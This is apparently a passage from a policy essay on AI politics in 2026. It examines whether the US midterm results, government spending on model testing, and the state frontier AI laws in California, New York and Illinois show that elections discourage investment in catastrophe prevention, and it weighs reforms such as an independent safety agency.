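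Leading the Future had mostly avoided contested general elections, preferring safe seats where the favourite would probably have won anyway. In late October, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Backing favourites can inflate a group's win rate. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

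### Pro-safety candidates

The Public First network supported candidates from both parties to advance the same cause. Gage lists four of its Democrats, who all won, and five of its Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than Public First's support did.

All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. The groups' lists total 11 names because Husted appears on both. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and as Gage says, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the Democratic wave.

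The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't rejecting the cause, and the result doesn't prove that a safety record is dangerous for a politician. Leading the Future defeated one advocate of regulation, but another won. Sledge suggests that the race persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile afterwards.

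Other candidates with records on AI did well. Rutinel, who unseated a Republican congressman, had sponsored what *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote a disputed AI transparency bill in California, also won a House seat. These victories make it hard to argue that supporting AI regulation ruins a candidate's chances, though they don't show that the bills won votes.

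Curi reports that advertisements from Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided AI, so most voters who saw Public First's advertisements may not have learned that they had anything to do with it. A safety record could still win a candidate votes by attracting donors. If donors respond to the record by spending $1 million on advertisements about grocery prices, the candidate may gain votes from people who have never heard of frontier AI. Premise 2 would then be right that voters overlook prevention but wrong about the reward. The 2026 results can't show how many votes Public First's candidates gained this way.

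### What voters disliked about AI

Voters gave at least five kinds of reason for wanting to restrain AI, and only one of them was catastrophe.

The most prominent AI issues were local. Residents worried about water, noise, land and, above all, electricity prices. Democrats could easily connect these worries with the rest of their campaign, since the cost of living was already the leading concern. Their House campaign committee urged attacks on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers.

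That message also appealed to people who simply disliked technology companies. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for arguments about billionaires and inequality. Andrews's advertisements in South Carolina presented Graham as more interested in promoting President Trump's data centre than in reducing constituents' living expenses. A voter could agree with those advertisements without having an opinion about whether companies should test their models.

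Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who worried that AI would ruin the careers they were just starting. Others feared going into debt to learn skills that would soon be worthless. Mamo concluded that people were angrier about losing control of their lives than about any one effect of AI.

Child safety was also an issue in AI politics, but the election results reveal little about it. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Florida's Republican attorney general featured his own lawsuit against OpenAI in his advertisements. A lawsuit gives an official something visible to claim credit for, which may make child safety more politically rewarding than preventing an AI takeover.

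Some campaigns raised the possibility of catastrophe. An advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election. He called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for a cabinet-level agency to regulate the technology. Even if voters found these ideas ridiculous, that did not stop him from winning a Senate seat.

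But El-Sayed explicitly linked AI to jobs and affordability, so even his supporters may have been voting on those issues. The exit polls can't separate these motives either. To do so, a pollster would have to ask voters worried about AI which harm worried them and whether that worry changed their vote.

Voters' motives matter because they affect which policies voters support. Someone worried about her electricity bill will reward a governor who makes data centres pay for their own power, and someone worried about her job may want limits on layoffs. Neither policy makes a dangerous model safer. A moratorium on new data centres might do so indirectly by leaving developers with less computing power. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.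 That would have a large effect on AI development, even though most of the moratoriums' supporters would be motivated by concerns other than model safety.

### Support for regulation without much choice

Americans wanted the government to be tougher on AI. Cygnal, Buchanan's firm, asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies, even though only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. Surveys found the same combination of wide support and low salience for disaster prevention.

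A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But NBC's exit poll found that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). People who have already decided to vote for a party often say it is better on whatever issue the pollster mentions.

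The parties differed less on frontier safety. Newsweek's ratings put the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress close together on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97, with higher scores meaning more support. A voter who cared deeply about testing AI models would often have had no strong reason to prefer either party.

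Salience may therefore be low because voters don't care enough about frontier safety to vote on it, or because they care but see no difference between the candidates. A survey experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on model testing as well as on taxes, abortion and party, and measuring how many votes the testing position gains. Gilens and colleagues' experiment on disasters left out most of these competing issues.

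### How far the results count against the argument

The midterms are strong evidence that voters don't automatically reward politicians for building AI infrastructure. Officials who want credit for a data centre now have to persuade people that it won't raise their bills, and many seem to have decided not to try.

The results are much weaker evidence against premise 2. They are consistent with either a small reward for supporting frontier safety or none. They suggest that the penalty is small, because candidates who openly favoured strict regulation won, and the industry's spending failed in the few close races where the industry tried hardest. But the same candidates might have lost in a year less favourable to Democrats.

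Voters were also judging promises more than results. In 2026, no senator or president could point to a catastrophe that a federal testing law had prevented, and voters would have had trouble believing such a claim.

The elections could still lead to more protection. Hashim argues that AI did not decide most votes for Congress, but that the large Democratic majorities make a strong law on frontier AI much more likely. If he is right, people who voted over petrol and corruption may get AI safety rules as a by-product. Premise 2 could then be true and the argument's conclusion still false, at least for a time.

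Later elections will test whether voters reward what the winners do. Australia's planned AI safety law may provide one test. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect United States voters in 2028 to judge Democrats by whether their AI policies have improved daily life. A law that lowers electricity bills could meet that standard, but a law that keeps a company from losing control of its model would not, because it would leave daily life unchanged.

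## What elected governments have spent and enacted on AI safety

By the US elections in November 2026, three states had enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk, President Trump had signed several orders on AI, and the British and American governments were both paying experts to test frontier models. If elections discourage prevention, we would expect governments to spend much less on this testing than on uses of AI that voters can see. We would also expect any safety laws to be weak, or at least to carry little political risk for the officials who passed them.

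### Public money

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million. A letter to congressional leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) puts it at $10 million, and the Institute for Progress, which thinks CAISI has far too little money for its job, puts it at $15 million.

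CAISI's annual budget of $11.0 million comes to about 3 cents per American. Disaster preparedness, which Healy and Malhotra considered badly neglected, received about 53 cents per person a year before the 2000 election. Shulman and Thornley's bundle of protective measures allowed up to $10 billion for AI over ten years, an average of up to $1 billion a year, or about 90 times CAISI's budget.

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly forty times as much per person as CAISI receives. British ministers face elections too, so elections can't be the only reason CAISI is so small.

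Both countries spend far more on getting AI built and used. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is £400 million a year, about six times the institute's funding, though some of it may pay for safety research. In April 2026 the government also set up a £500 million fund to back British AI companies, according to SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026).

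American support for AI is harder to add up because much of it takes the form of state tax exemptions. Virginia's data-centre exemption alone cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's auditors, or 84 times CAISI's budget.

For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $17 million, to $28 million. The same request would cut about $707 million from the main civilian cyberdefence agency and spend more on AI research, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Officials talk about cyberattacks more than any other AI danger, so the cut is hard to reconcile with a strategy of prevention. However, Congress usually changes such requests substantially.

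### What the budgets leave out

These ratios are what the argument predicts, but they don't measure underprovision. A country can spend far more on roads than on crash tests and still test its cars enough. To show that CAISI is underfunded, one would need to know what it could achieve with another million dollars.

Spending labelled as AI safety is also an imperfect measure of spending on protection. Gates and Szakal write that CAISI's extra $17 million is meant both to speed up AI innovation and the "global adoption of American AI" and to fund testing, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Part of America's safety budget is therefore for deployment. Some protection is also outside that budget, such as the classified tests of models' hacking abilities that Trump ordered in June 2026.

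The biggest omission from government budgets is rules, because companies pay most of the cost of compliance. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Even with ten times the money, it couldn't test a model if the developer refused. A legislature could make those tests compulsory while spending almost nothing. Laws are therefore better evidence than budgets of how much protection governments have provided.

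### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The bill would also have required identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power and authorized the state attorney general to prosecute harms, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*. An early version would have created a state division to oversee frontier models, but legislators dropped that provision before the final vote.

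Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward 2026). The law applies to "catastrophic risk", defined as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. This threshold is far lower than the 5 billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition, so the law covers events that voters would survive and remember. But SB 53 leaves the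 decision to release a model with the company, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for making that decision recklessly.

Term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again both when he vetoed the first bill and when he signed the second, so they can't explain why he treated the bills differently. His national ambitions can't explain it on their own either, since commentators were discussing him as a future presidential candidate in both years. The bills differed a great deal, and he may have wanted the weaker kind of law all along.

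### New York and Illinois

New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks and required them to report safety incidents to the public, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The final law doesn't bar any release. The legislature had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports.

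New York's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes its main requirements. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The catastrophes the law covers include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so New York legislated against loss of control before it had happened on any serious scale.

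However, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy has benefits, since a published report might show criminals how to repeat an attack, and companies may be franker in private. But it also prevents a challenger from using the reports to show that the governor ignored a growing danger, and makes it harder for the governor to prove that she dealt with one.

Hochul faced no term limit and was campaigning for re-election in 2026. In September her new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire, and she said the state might require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the office opened its registration portal, and Hochul launched a university AI research centre with $55 million in funding. The law depends on an oversight office with enough staff,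 but that is harder to explain to voters than a kill switch or a research centre.

The state's separately elected attorney general, Letitia James, has since announced her own enforcement team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She may have more reason than a governor to enforce the law because voters notice lawsuits.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Its governor, J. B. Pritzker, was seeking a third term. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach of all three states, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that mandatory transparency is the right way to start. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, in which case the laws would also protect people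 in the other 47 states, who can't vote for these three governors.

These laws are evidence against the claim that elections lead politicians to do nothing until people have died. They fit a milder claim quite well, that politicians act early mainly when voters give up little. Each governor could announce a pioneering safety law at little cost to taxpayers, and none of the laws delays a product that voters want.

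### Trump's orders

Trump, who can't run again, has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

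An executive order can't repeal a state law, and two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by April 2026 (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). States kept legislating, and six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing what he had warned them against.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring rather than catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

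That same month, Trump was due to sign an order on the safety of frontier models. A draft gave the government 90 days to examine the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June, he privately signed a final version that cut the review to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

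The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns hacking. The National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous cyber abilities, and their developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order does not address models that escape human control, and it rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences.

In late September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on further voluntary standards, including independent audits. He planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety while backing a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the standards binding. Trump also ordered agencies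 to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The new name doesn't make any model safer, but a legal definition could matter for later rules.

### Congress and the European Union

Congress came closer to binding federal rules in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. In exchange, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group told Congress the plan did too little about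 advanced AI.

The same two members have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As written, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The election may have changed what she thought voters wanted, or what she could get passed.

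Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the new date would be August 2028.

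The European Commission's proposal to delay costly AI rules did not change the duties on catastrophic risk, although it is sometimes treated as a general retreat on AI safety. It is also weak evidence about elections, because voters don't choose the commissioners, who wanted the delay anyway. However, national governments and the European Parliament must approve such changes.

### Whether it mattered who could run again

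| Decision | Could the official run again? | Duty on catastrophic risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | No | None | Never became law |
| Newsom signs SB 53, 2025 | No | Published plans and incident reports | In force |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | Published plans and incident reports | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Pritzker's Illinois enacts SB 315, 2026 | Yes | Published plans and incident reports | Starts in 2027 |
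| Trump orders a review of models, 2026 | No | Cyber tests only, if the developer agrees | Voluntary |

The studies of term limits suggested that a lame duck might put less effort into prevention, follow her own beliefs, or stop courting an organised group. There is little sign of reduced effort on AI. Trump, for example, has been very active on it, though not always in favour of safety.

The idea that lame ducks follow their own beliefs fits better, but this is weak evidence for it, because anyone can think of a belief that explains both of Newsom's decisions. Polis is a more useful case because he stated his reservations publicly when he signed Colorado's original law in 2024, two years before he signed the weaker one. But he was term-limited both times, and by 2026 the federal government was also suing his state.

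Testing whether lame ducks stop courting organised groups would require an official who made similar decisions before and after losing the right to run. None of these officials did, because frontier AI became a political issue too recently.

The term limit seems to have made little difference, since California's term-limited governor and two governors seeking re-election ended up with much the same law. But New York and Illinois could copy California's law, so the three cases are not independent. Five decisions by four politicians are also too few to settle the question.

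### Other reasons for weak rules

Elections are only one of several plausible reasons why these rules are weak. The best direct evidence is for lobbying, from the reported calls to Trump in May and the years of lobbying before Newsom signed SB 53. But the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of elections, because a politician may listen to a company in the hope of campaign money. To separate them, researchers could test whether lobbying works equally well on officials who will never run for office again and have no party candidate to help. If it does, the companies must be offering something other than help winning elections, such as good arguments or a future job.

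Competition with other countries also played a part. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed the order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, and many officials worry that China would overtake an America that slowed down. This fear could explain why he cut 60 days from the review, but not why CAISI's budget is small, because paying more testers doesn't slow anyone down and might speed up the reviews. If fear of China were the main cause, governments would readily adopt safety measures that took no time, and would accept slower releases once China agreed to the same limits, whereas officials thinking only of votes would still neglect measures that voters can't see.

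Some officials probably don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The June order fits this explanation, since it covers hacking, which officials have seen for themselves, but not loss of control, which most have not seen. A good test would be to watch what officials do after a secret briefing convinces them of the danger. If they act, disbelief had been holding them back, but if they still do nothing, the electoral explanation would look much stronger.

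Others may accept the danger but doubt that anyone knows which rules would help. This is the most respectable explanation, and it fits Newsom's record, since a governor unsure what to require might sensibly start by making companies disclose what they do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds growing agreement on published safety frameworks even as politicians have turned against regulation. Frazier and Thierer go further in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, arguing that costly state rules will harm innovation that improves people's lives.

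However, a government that was really unsure which rules worked would pay generously for research and testing, which cost little compared with the size of the AI industry. Britain has done this to some extent. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the administration did ask for more. But even $28 million would be a small sum for a government seriously trying to find out which rules work.

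Several of these explanations probably apply at once, and electoral incentives could make each problem worse. For example, a governor who is unsure about a rule and hears from companies that it will make them leave has little reason to investigate further if no voter will thank her for getting it right.

### Taking decisions away from politicians

Governments have met a similar problem with interest rates. A finance minister who cuts rates before an election can benefit from the boom and leave someone else to deal with the inflation. Many countries therefore let a central bank set rates, and give its leaders long terms so that politicians can't easily dismiss them. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, can serve for 14 years.

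An AI safety agency head with a ten-year term would not have to win elections, so she would have no electoral reason to favor visible projects over prevention. She could also read confidential incident reports and judge work that voters can't see.

But anyone can check whether a central bank has met a target such as 2% inflation, while nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. After ten years without a catastrophe, legislators would not know whether the agency had done its job well or just been lucky. Its head might also avoid unpopular warnings to protect her reputation, or go easy on companies that could later hire her.

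Today's institutes are far less independent. In a 2025 speech in Munich, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, with a new emphasis. It now concentrates on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The Trump administration also removed "safety" from the American institute's name that year. Kyle may have been right about the priorities, but a minister could use the same power to redirect an institute before an election.

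Funding is another weak point. The June draft in Congress would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. Authorisation only permits later spending, so Congress would still have had to vote for the money, although the firm treats the draft as a funded mandate. In Britain, OpenAI and Microsoft are helping to pay for the institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Money from companies doesn't depend on voters, but it could make the institute reluctant to criticise them.

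Even a legally independent agency can follow the president. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission five seats, to be held by members of more than one party. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in 2025. In July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws, in line with an order Trump had signed seven months earlier.

Delegation faces a serious democratic objection, because how much danger people should accept in return for new medicines and higher incomes depends on what they value, and experts have no special claim to decide that. The usual answer is that elected politicians set the goal and the agency works out how to reach it, as with inflation. For AI, the goal is hard to separate from the means. In Jones's model, the right amount to spend depends heavily on the estimate of the risk, so an agency that made the estimate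 would nearly decide the spending too, and voters could not remove it if it estimated badly.

A more modest reform would give an institute guaranteed funding for several years, a director whom ministers can't dismiss without cause, and the right to test models and publish the results without permission. Politicians would still decide which models companies may release, but they would find it harder to claim that they hadn't known about a danger. Challengers could use the published results as evidence when they criticize the government, though voters could still ignore the reports.
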